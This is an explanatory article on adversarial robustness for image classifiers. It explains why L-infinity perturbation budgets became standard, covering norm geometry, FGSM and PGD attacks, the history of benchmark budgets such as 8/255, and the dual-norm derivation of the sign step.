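# Choosing the L-infinity norm for adversarial perturbation budgets: geometry, maximum displacement and the relation to Euclidean distance

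## What is a perturbation budget, and how is its size measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The alteration is called the perturbation, and the perturbation budget is the largest size it may have. The choice of measure determines which alterations count as small, such as a faint change to every part of an image or a drastic change to a few parts. Most work on image classifiers limits the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any single number in the input.

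Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, date research on adversarial attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled linear spam filters by editing the body of an e-mail. Attackers in that early work could rewrite as much of the message as they liked. Around 2014, researchers discovered that neural networks fail after changes too small for a person to notice, and from then on the size of the change became part of the definition of an adversarial example.

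### One image and the attacker's problem

The best-known example uses a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved the numbers that make up the photograph up or down by the same tiny amount. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, changed its answer to "gibbon", although the two pictures look the same to a human eye (University of Idaho, *Lecture 1 Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2020).

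A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), called coordinates. A grey pixel supplies one coordinate and a colour pixel supplies three, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, uses 32 by 32 colour images, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, another list of d numbers, and the model classifies x + δ.

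To search for a good δ the attacker needs some sign of progress, and a bare "right" or "wrong" gives none. Attackers therefore work with the loss, the number that training drives down. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The attacker's problem is then:

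maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ is the model's weights, which the attacker cannot change. ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm, and ε (epsilon) is the budget. Cevher (2024) states the problem in this form in a lecture on adversarial examples and names L-infinity as the most common choice of norm. For images, every coordinate of x + δ must also be a valid pixel value. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer replaces y with that answer and minimises the loss instead of maximising it.

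The loss only partly determines whether an answer is wrong. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) guarantees a correct answer, because the correct class then has more than half of the probability. A loss above 2.30 (the logarithm of 10) guarantees an error, because the correct class has less than a tenth and some other class must have more. Between those values, whether the answer is correct depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other nine classes.

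The norm and the budget are part of the threat model, which fully specifies what an attacker may do and know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the set of allowed perturbations only as a threat model, not as a complete theory of what looks similar to people. Specifying the threat model lets two laboratories test against the same attacker.

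### Four measures

Four measures appear in the literature:

- L-infinity, the largest coordinate change: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δ_d|)
- L2, the Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)
- L1, the sum of absolute changes: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|
- L0, the number of changed coordinates: ‖δ‖₀ = the count of i with δᵢ ≠ 0

The perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.05) changes an input with four coordinates. Its largest absolute change is 0.1, so its L-infinity size is 0.1. The squared changes add up to 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.0025 = 0.0225, so its L2 size is the square root, 0.15. The absolute changes add up to 0.25, which is its L1 size. Three of the changes are nonzero, so its L0 size is 3.

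L1 and L2 come from one formula, (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p = 1 and p = 2. L-infinity is the limit of that formula as p grows, which is how *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023) introduces it. In the example, the formula gives 0.25 for p = 1, 0.15 for p = 2, 0.12 for p = 4 and 0.107 for p = 10. The values approach 0.1 because the largest entry dominates the sum as p rises.

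The measures can disagree about which of two perturbations is larger:

| Perturbation | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 3 |
| the same, doubled | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 3 |
| (0.15, 0, 0, 0) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| (0.075, 0.075, 0.075, 0.075) | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 4 |

The perturbations in the last two rows have the same Euclidean length. Of the two, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows only the evenly spread one, while an L1 budget of 0.2 allows only the concentrated one.

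The doubled row also shows why L0 is not a norm. A norm must scale with the vector, so doubling a perturbation must double its size, but the L0 count stays at 3 however large the three changes become. L0 meets the other requirements for a norm. It obeys the triangle inequality, since the sum of two perturbations cannot change more coordinates than the two change between them, and only the zero perturbation has a count of zero. *Are adversarial examples inevitable? (2018)* calls L0 a "semi-norm", which is loose, because a semi-norm must scale too. Because L0 ignores the size of each change, an L0 budget does not limit how far a changed coordinate can move, and the only limit is the range of valid pixel values.

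### The shapes of the budgets

The perturbations within a budget of ε form a set called the norm ball, whose shape depends on the norm. In two dimensions, the L-infinity ball is a square with corners at (±ε, ±ε), the L2 ball is a disc of radius ε, and the L1 ball is a diamond with corners on the axes at distance ε from the centre. In three dimensions, these become a cube, a solid ball and an octahedron.

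A change of ε to a single coordinate has size exactly ε in all three norms, so the three shapes meet on the axes. Elsewhere the diamond lies inside the disc and the disc inside the square. Along the diagonal, where both coordinates change equally, the diamond ends at (0.5ε, 0.5ε), the disc at about (0.71ε, 0.71ε) and the square at (ε, ε). The areas are 2ε² for the diamond, 3.14ε² for the disc and 4ε² for the square. In three dimensions the volumes are further apart, at 1.33ε³, 4.19ε³ and 8ε³. The Euclidean distance from the centre of the cube to its corners grows in proportion to the square root of d, the number of coordinates, which is in the thousands for real images.

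In the plane, an L0 budget of 1 permits only points on the two axes, so the set is a cross. The limits on pixel values restrict it to a finite segment of each axis. In three dimensions, a budget of 1 gives a segment of each of the three axes, and a budget of 2 gives a piece of each of the three planes that contain two axes. The cross is not convex, because (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) each change one coordinate but their midpoint, (0.1, 0.1), changes two.

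### Coordinates, pixels and brightness levels

Budgets in published work are ambiguous in two ways. One is whether L0 counts pixels or coordinates. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs. Changing all three colours of ten pixels therefore gives an L0 distance of 10 by their count and 30 by coordinates. They relax this rule when they compare their attack with others that do not follow it.

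The size of a budget also depends on the scale of the pixel values. A digital image usually stores each coordinate in 8 bits, which allows 256 brightness levels from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide these values by 255, so that black is 0 and full brightness is 1. This divides L-infinity, L2 and L1 sizes by 255 but leaves L0 unchanged. One level becomes 1/255, or about 0.0039, and the common L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, means eight brightness levels. A coordinate at 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, while one at 3 may only range from 0 to 11, because 0 is the minimum. The three coordinates of a colour pixel can change independently, so red may rise by eight levels while green falls by eight.

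Papers do not always measure ε on the same scale. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.3 for MNIST, a set of grey-scale handwritten digits. The 8 counts levels out of 255, while the 0.3 is a fraction of the full range, or about 76 levels, so the MNIST budget is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. Goodfellow and colleagues give ε as 0.007 for the panda image and explain that this is the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's own conversion to real numbers. On the 0 to 1 scale, 0.007 would be almost two steps. Their CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to images that had already been preprocessed, so converting it to brightness levels requires knowing what the preprocessing did.

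L-infinity budgets also have a sensible upper limit. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move every coordinate by more than half the range can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so a classifier can't tell the images apart. An earlier paper reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, but it had tried only a weak, single-step attack, and no model could have withstood a thorough attack at that budget.

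### Gradients, PGD and adversarial training

White-box attacks usually rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient is a list of d numbers, one per coordinate, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate increases. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients for training, also computes this one efficiently. The attacker uses it to adjust the image while keeping the weights fixed, the reverse of what happens in training. The simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every coordinate by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.

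Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Whenever a step leaves the norm ball, the attack moves back to the nearest point inside it. For L-infinity, this means clipping each coordinate to within the budget of its original value. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels and a budget of 8. A coordinate that starts at 120 and rises at every step reaches 128 after four steps; a fifth would take it to 130, so clipping puts it back at 128. The attack usually starts from a random point in the ball, and attackers often repeat it from several. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points on a handful of test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient methods rarely do much better than PGD, though there could still be an isolated point of much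 higher loss that none of the runs reached.

In adversarial training, the trainer attacks each batch of images using the model's current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The goal is to find the weights θ that minimise the maximum loss within the ball around each image, averaged over the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version that gave equal weight to clean images and FGSM images, and on MNIST it cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples instead.

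Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. Strictly, it should cover every perturbation in the ball, but nobody can try them all, so a measured figure depends on the attack and can be too high but not too low. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. With the same budget of 8 levels for each attack, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

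### A fixed budget or the smallest perturbation

FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which take ε as given and raise the loss as much as they can. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest δ, in the chosen measure, for which x + δ is a valid image and the model's answer on it is wrong. This formulation is older. Serban and colleagues build it into their definition of an adversarial example, and Carlini and Wagner's attacks use it, with separate versions for L0, L2 and L-infinity. A fixed-budget attack may use all of ε and produce a confident error, while a minimum-norm attack aims only to reach the point where the answer flips.

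In principle, a single minimum-norm run gives robust accuracy at every budget, while a fixed-budget run gives it at only one. If the smallest successful perturbation for an image has size r, a perfect fixed-budget attack succeeds when ε is at least r and fails otherwise. Suppose five correctly classified images have smallest L-infinity perturbations of 2, 5, 7, 9 and 15 levels. At a budget of 8, two of the five are still classified correctly, so robust accuracy is 40%; at a budget of 4, it is 80%. Real attacks may miss the true minimum, so the sizes they find are upper bounds, and the robust accuracy computed from them may be too high.

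Papers on the two families of attacks also tend to report different numbers. According to *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), papers on fixed-budget attacks give the success rate at a stated ε, while papers on minimum-norm attacks give the mean or median perturbation size. The median is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed, which is 7 levels in the example above. Converting either figure into the other requires the full curve of success rate against budget.

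Public rankings of defences mostly use a single budget. RobustBench, the usual leaderboard, scores each model with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, at one ε for each norm. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that the more robust of two models at one budget can be the less robust at another. When they moved ε away from the RobustBench value, all ten ImageNet models in their L-infinity comparison moved at least two places in the ranking, and on CIFAR-10, under L2, 17 defences moved five or more.

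## Why is the L-infinity limit so common?

Researchers first justified the L-infinity limit with an argument about the precision of digital images. That argument supports only budgets much smaller than those in general use. The norm is popular mostly because it is easy to compute with and because later papers had to match earlier benchmarks.

### The precision argument

An 8-bit image cannot record a difference in brightness smaller than one level, or 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should therefore give two inputs the same answer if every coordinate differs by less than that. This condition is an L-infinity limit. An L2 limit would not capture it, because the attacker could use the whole budget on one coordinate. An L2 budget of 0.5, for example, lets a single coordinate move by 127 levels, which the image would record. The argument also supports using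 the same ε for every coordinate, since the file stores each one with 8 bits.

Rounding justifies only a tiny budget. If an attacker adds 0.4 of a level to a coordinate at 120 and saves the image, rounding returns the coordinate to 120. Rounding in the camera justifies a slightly larger budget of one level. If two scenes would read 120.4 and 120.6 at the same point, they differ by only a fifth of a level, but the camera records 120 for one and 121 for the other, so a classifier that treats the scenes alike has to tolerate a change of one full level. This argument doesn't extend to the usual CIFAR-10 budget of eight levels, which survives saving. A file format would round away a change that large only if it recorded about 16 shades instead of 256.

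The argument does expose a real fault within its narrow range. The panda perturbation changed pixel values by at most one level. Carlini and Wagner later made Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier from Google, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Flipping that bit raises an even value by one and lowers an odd value by one, so their attacker had less freedom than an L-infinity budget of 1/255 allows.

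For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger budget, 0.25 of the full range, and justified it differently. Each pixel of a scanned digit in effect records either ink or no ink. With a budget of 0.25, a blank pixel can rise only to 0.25 and a fully inked one can fall only to 0.75, so treating every value above 0.5 as ink recovers the original digit. The same reasoning applies to the later budget of 0.3 and to any other budget below 0.5. It does not apply to photographs, where intermediate shades matter. For their CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1, they give only the scale, in a footnote. The preprocessed images had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the budget is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

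### A limit that is easy to compute with

An L-infinity budget restricts each coordinate without reference to the others. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, wrote the whole projection as one formula. For a coordinate with original value x and proposed value x′, on the 0 to 255 scale, the new value is

min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}

With ε = 8, if a coordinate starts at 250 and the attack would raise it to 261, the formula gives 255, the highest valid brightness. One line of code enforces both the budget and the pixel range because each sets a minimum and maximum value for every coordinate.

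Other norms are harder to combine with the pixel range. To bring a perturbation back into an L2 ball, the attacker shrinks all of its coordinates by a common factor, which depends on the length of the whole vector. Clipping to the pixel range afterwards gives an allowed image, but usually not the nearest one. The L1 attack that Scionis and colleagues use instead computes an exact projection onto the overlap of the L1 ball and the pixel range. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, work with values of p between 1 and 2, where the best linear step within both limits depends on a multiplier that all coordinates share. Finding this multiplier, which an L-infinity step doesn't need, takes time proportional to d log d for d coordinates.

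The sign step of FGSM also takes little computation. It needs only one run of backpropagation, and it would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear. Earlier attacks took far more computation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ran an iterative optimiser called L-BFGS on a weighted sum of distortion and loss, and searched over the weight until they found the smallest perturbation that worked. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the amount of computation had made training on adversarial examples impractical.

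Computation time still mattered once PGD became the standard for training, because each attack step adds a full backpropagation pass. Seven steps per batch therefore multiply the training time by roughly seven. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), the first work to scale PGD training to ImageNet, used 53 machines, including three spares.

However, speed is not a reason to choose L-infinity over L2. The best linear step under an L2 budget also has a simple formula, the gradient rescaled to length ε. It needs the same single run of backpropagation. Much of the speedup came from treating the loss as linear, which works for either norm.

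The sign step makes step sizes easier to choose, which is the reason Mądry and colleagues give for using it. Every coordinate moves by a known amount, so the attacker can count how many steps it takes to reach the edge of the budget. Kurakin and colleagues moved each coordinate by one intensity level at a time and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16, which are two and four more than needed to reach the edge.

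An L-infinity budget of eight levels lets each coordinate change by up to eight levels, whether the image is 32 or 224 pixels wide, while the L2 length of a uniform change grows with the number of coordinates. This is convenient, but L2 can also be adjusted for image size. Szegedy and colleagues divided the squared length by the number of pixels before taking the root, which gives a root-mean-square change that does not depend on image size. However, a small average does not guarantee a small change in every coordinate. On a CIFAR-10 image, a root-mean-square change of one level could be one level in every coordinate, or 55 levels in a single coordinate and none in the rest.

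### How the standard budgets arose

The first measurements on neural networks did not set a perturbation budget. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that produced a chosen wrong answer, then reported its size. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 of the range over 64 images, or about 1.7 levels. For their MNIST models, it ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, or about 15 to 36 levels.

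Goodfellow and colleagues switched to a fixed L-infinity budget the following year, but in 2016 Carlini and Wagner found L0, L2 and L-infinity all still in wide use. Carlini and Wagner declined to pick a best norm themselves, but noted that Goodfellow and colleagues considered L-infinity the best choice.

Kurakin and colleagues chose their range for ImageNet by experiment. They attacked Inception v3 on all 50,000 validation images with budgets from 2 to 128 levels. Even at the smallest budgets, the single-step attack halved the share of images that the model classified correctly. At the largest, it also made the images unrecognisable to people. They limited their later experiments to 16 levels because they judged that such changes look like slight noise, if anyone notices them at all, and because attacks still succeed often at that size. File precision played no part in the choice. Later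 work tested the judgement about visibility on human observers.

The cap of 16 reappeared in Google Brain's competition at the 2017 NIPS conference, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which presents the method that won both attack tracks, reports that the test set had 5,000 images like those in ImageNet and that the budgets ranged from 4 to 16. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper about the same type of contest, explains that the organisers picked a whole number in that range and passed it to the programs only at test time, so entrants could not tune an attack to one value.

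The MNIST and CIFAR-10 values come mainly from Mądry and colleagues, who trained and tested at 0.3 on MNIST and 8 levels on CIFAR-10. Citing Goodfellow and colleagues, they call the L-infinity ball a "natural notion" of an allowed change, and they leave better measures of visual similarity to future research. They do not derive either number, but 0.3 is a little above the earlier 0.25, and 8 is within the range that Kurakin's team had explored.

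Feasibility may also have played a part. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports an attempt to retrain the MNIST model at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1, and training failed at every budget above 0.3. This is consistent with 0.3 being about the largest budget the method could handle, but it isn't direct evidence of why Mądry's team chose it. The team also published its models and invited others to break them, which gave later attackers a reason to keep the same budgets.

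Later papers wrote the number in different ways. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the CIFAR-10 budget as 0.031 and equates it with 8/256, while most papers now write 8/255, or 0.0314. The difference is negligible for an attack that feeds real numbers straight into the model. It matters if the attacker has to save an ordinary 8-bit image, because 0.031 is 7.9 levels, so a strict limit allows a change of only seven.

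L2 could still have become the default. The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge drew about 2,000 submissions and scored each defence by the average L2 distance an attacker needed to fool it. The winning entry came from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) and beat the runner-up by 11.41% on that measure. Within a few years, researchers were routinely testing new L-infinity attacks on that paper's published models.

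### How benchmarks fixed the numbers

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made these customary limits the rules for its leaderboards. The limits are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and 4/255 for L-infinity on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took them from earlier papers and say that researchers had chosen them so that the true label of every image stays the same.

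Preserving the label is a much looser requirement than the one about precision. An image of a frog still shows a frog after many changes that a camera records and a person can see. Preserving the label therefore rules out some budgets as too large, but it could justify six or twelve levels as well as eight.

In the 2021 version of the paper, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard listed 63 models for L-infinity and 18 for L2. CIFAR-100 had 14 and ImageNet had 6, all for L-infinity. A leaderboard like this reinforces the convention it adopted, since a team that trains a defence with another budget or norm loses points in the ranking that readers check first. Attack research narrowed too. Croce and colleagues observed that authors kept testing new L-infinity attacks on the same two sets of published models, and worried that some attacks had overfitted to those models. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry's team,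 the best two attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises the choice of 8/255. In its experiments, simple detectors caught nearly all images that AutoAttack had altered at this budget, while other attacks succeeded about as often and were much harder to detect. Detection also seemed to get easier at higher resolutions. This is a fair objection to 8/255 as a model of a stealthy attacker, but a weaker one to the benchmark as a stress test, because a defence that withstands every change of up to eight levels also withstands the subtler changes within that limit.

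The numbers have nevertheless lasted. In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues used the following reference budgets, all on the 0 to 1 pixel scale:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 12 | 40 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| L-infinity | 8/255 | 4/255 |

The budgets in the table do not follow a single standard of size. If an attacker spreads each CIFAR-10 budget evenly over all 3,072 coordinates, each coordinate can change by one level under L1, 2.3 levels under L2 and eight levels under L-infinity. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, the figures are 0.07, 2.0 and four levels. The L1 allowance per coordinate is about fifteen times smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, while the L2 allowance hardly differs.

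### Current use

Most defences are still trained on L-infinity perturbations. Of the 30 defended models that Scionis and colleagues tested, 22 were trained only on L-infinity perturbations (12 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models and all 10 ImageNet models). Of the other eight, four were trained on L2, two on L0, one on L1 and one on a mixture of L1, L2 and L-infinity. The team took the models from the RobustBench leaderboard and from their original sources, so the proportion partly reflects which kinds of models do well on that leaderboard.

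One advantage of the L-infinity limit's popularity is that robustness is measured better under it. Scionis and colleagues scored combinations of attacks by how close they came to the smallest perturbations found by any attack in the study, with 100% for a perfect match. On 13 defences set aside for testing, tripling the number of queries to the model raised the average score by 1.12 points under L1 and 0.73 under L2, but by only 0.28 under L-infinity, where it started at 99.29%. They attribute this to the amount of work already done on L-infinity attacks.

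AutoAttack, the standard tool, shows the same pattern. At the reference budgets, the new attacks reduced robust accuracy on those 13 defences by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did under L2, while AutoAttack remained stronger by 0.2 points under L-infinity. An L-infinity result from AutoAttack is therefore somewhat more trustworthy than the matching L2 result. That is a good reason to keep reporting L-infinity results, although it is unrelated to what makes two images similar.

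Duhme and colleagues are more critical of the habit. They complain that researchers default to p = 1, 2 or infinity "without further investigation", and often pick ε arbitrarily and then justify it by looking at a few altered images. They propose choosing ε separately for each model, dataset and norm, so that the attack cuts accuracy to a third of its normal value. For a model that is right 90% of the time, ε is set to bring accuracy down to 30%. This makes attacks in different norms comparable, but it can't be used to rank defences, because every model ends up with the same relative loss of accuracy and robustness shows up only in the size of the budget.

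### Beyond image classifiers

Attacks on vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, often use an L-infinity limit too. These models receive images as the same kind of list of brightness values, so existing attack code and budgets need little adjustment.

The L-infinity limit suits other kinds of input poorly, and Carlini and Wagner caution that each domain needs its own measure of distance. Text is the clearest case. A language model receives text as a list of numbered tokens, each a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The numbers are only labels, so token 4,013 need not resemble token 4,012, and changing every number by one would turn a sentence into nonsense. An attacker could instead make small changes to the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model, but the result would usually match no actual text. It makes more sense to count how many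 tokens the attacker replaces, as an L0 budget does, or to check whether the meaning stays the same.

Malicious software raises a similar problem. The attacker wants a file that still does its damage but that a detector labels harmless. Adding one to every byte would almost certainly break the program, while inserting a long block of new bytes in a part that never runs may not change its behaviour. In a table of medical or financial records, each column has its own unit, so a single ε has no fixed meaning until someone decides how many years of age should equal a thousand dollars of income.

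Even with images, the limit assumes an attacker who can adjust every pixel slightly. Someone trying to fool a face-recognition camera usually can't. Kurakin and colleagues contrast their own attacks with those of Sharif and colleagues (2016), who printed patterned spectacle frames. Those attackers could change only the pixels the frames covered, but by as much as they liked.

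## Why does the sign of the gradient raise the loss most?

An L-infinity budget limits each coordinate separately, so when the loss is linear, an attacker can choose the best change to each coordinate independently. That change is always a full ε in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. Under the other norms, the coordinates share one budget, so the best step is different.

### Deriving the sign step

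Let g = (g₁, …, g_d) be the gradient of the loss at the original input. For a small perturbation,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

The right-hand side is the linearised loss. The attacker cannot change L(x), so the task is to make the sum, which is the inner product of g and δ, as large as possible. Each term of the sum involves one coordinate of δ, and the budget only requires that coordinate to lie between −ε and ε. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, which the attacker reaches with δᵢ = ε if gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε if it is negative. The best step and its gain are therefore

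δ = ε sign(g), with gain ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the formula in 2014 without spelling out these steps. Meyer (2017) worked through them in *Notes on Maximization of Inner Products over Norm Balls*. Meyer also points out that if gᵢ is zero, any permitted value of δᵢ gives the same gain, so the best step is not unique. FGSM leaves that coordinate unchanged because the sign of zero is zero.

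Pixel limits, like the L-infinity budget, apply to each coordinate separately, so clipping the sign step to the valid range still gives the exact maximum of the linearised loss.

Without those limits, the best step is a corner of the cube, where every coordinate has changed by ε or −ε. At any other point in the cube, at least one coordinate can still move in the direction that raises the loss, unless its gradient is zero. The cube for a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners, but we can read the best one from the signs of the gradient without a search.

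### The best step under other norms

For a norm with exponent p, Hölder's inequality limits what any step can gain:

g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

With a budget of ε, the gain is therefore at most ε‖g‖_q, where the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. L2 is its own dual, since 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other, so the gain from an L-infinity attack is proportional to the L1 norm of the gradient.

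Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the step that reaches this limit. In terms of q, it is

δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

With p = 2 the exponent q − 1 is 1, so the step points along the gradient. As p grows towards infinity, the exponent falls to 0 and all the factors in brackets become 1, leaving only the signs. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and every coordinate of the step shrinks to 0 except the one with the largest gradient. An L1 budget counts a change of a given size equally in every coordinate, so a linear attacker uses the whole budget on the coordinate where it raises the loss most. If several coordinates tie for the largest gradient, they can share the budget in any proportion.

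L0 is not a norm, so it has no dual norm, and without a cap on each change the linearised gain has no maximum. If the attacker may change k coordinates by at most c each, it should choose the k coordinates with the largest gradients in absolute value. For images, the pixel range caps each change, but the cap differs between coordinates. On the 0 to 1 scale, a coordinate at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, while one at 0.2 can rise by 0.8. The attacker should then rank coordinates by the size of the gradient multiplied by how far the coordinate can move in the direction that raises the loss.

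| Budget | Best linear step | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ε | ε in every coordinate, with the signs of the gradient | ε‖g‖₁ |
| L2, ε | along the gradient, with length ε | ε‖g‖₂ |
| L1, ε | all of ε on the coordinate with the largest gradient | ε‖g‖∞ |
| L0, k changes of at most c | c on each of the k coordinates with the largest gradients | c times the sum of those k gradients, in absolute value |
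| General p, ε | the formula above | ε‖g‖_q |

If the gradient is (10, 1, 1, 1) and the L-infinity budget is 0.1, the sign step is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). To first order, this step raises the loss by 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.3, and its Euclidean length is 0.2. An L2 attacker with a budget of 0.2 would take a step of about (0.197, 0.020, 0.020, 0.020), which has the same Euclidean length but raises the loss by about 2.03. Even the step (0.2, 0, 0, 0), which changes only the first coordinate, raises it by 2.0.

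The sign step is therefore the steepest per unit of L-infinity norm, but not per unit of Euclidean distance. In this example, it raises the loss less than an L2 step of the same Euclidean length because it moves the three weak coordinates as far as the strong one. The L2 step moves the first coordinate ten times as far as the others, and the best step for p = 4 moves it about 2.15 times as far. If the gradient were (1, 1, 1, 1), the sign step and the L2 step would be identical, so the angle between them depends on how uneven the gradient is.

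### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used the sign step to explain why adversarial examples exist. Suppose a linear model computes a score w·x from an input with d coordinates, and let m be the average absolute size of its weights. A sign step of size ε changes the score by εmd, so the change grows with the number of coordinates even though the L-infinity budget stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography" (steganography is hiding a message in an innocent picture), because the model responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights even when the picture contains much stronger patterns.

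With d = 3,072, weights that all have absolute size 0.01, and ε = 8/255, the sign step changes the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has mean zero and standard deviation √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.017. The sign step changes the score about 55 times as much as a typical random choice, although both perturbations change every coordinate by eight levels and have the same Euclidean length. Doubling the image's width and height quadruples the number of coordinates, which raises the change from the sign step to about 3.9 but the standard deviation for random signs to only about 0.035.

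If the model answers "cat" for positive scores and "dog" for negative ones, a change of 0.96 can change the answer only when the score is within 0.96 of zero. Dual norms give the exact distance to the boundary, which is |w·x| / ‖w‖₁ in L-infinity and |w·x| / ‖w‖₂ in Euclidean distance. In the example ‖w‖₁ is 30.7, so an attacker can flip a score of 0.5 with a budget of about 0.016, or roughly four levels. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, states that a linear classifier has adversarial examples close by in Euclidean distance when the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector.

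### The experiments of 2014

The first test was logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s, with a budget of 0.25. For this model, the sign step is exactly the worst perturbation. The loss is nonlinear in the score, but it always rises as the score moves towards the wrong side, so the largest shift in the score gives the largest loss. Every 3 is shifted in the same direction, and every 7 in the opposite direction. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that this single pattern raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

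They then tried the same budget on all ten digits, using models with a curved or piecewise-linear response. Softmax regression, which computes one linear score per digit, misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, built from units that each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Averaging twelve maxout networks hardly helped, as the error rate was 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group and 87.9% when it targeted only one member.

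Comparing FGSM with random noise isolates the effect of the signs. Goodfellow's team trained one maxout network on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on images with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Against FGSM, these networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as without special training, while adversarial training reduced the rate to 17.9%. The first kind of noise lies at a corner of the cube, as an FGSM perturbation does, so the two are exactly the same size. Training on it gives little protection because a random corner is nearly always harmless. With 784 pixels and weights of equal size, a random corner typically shifts a linear score by only 1/28 as much as the worst corner does, and half the time the shift lowers the loss.

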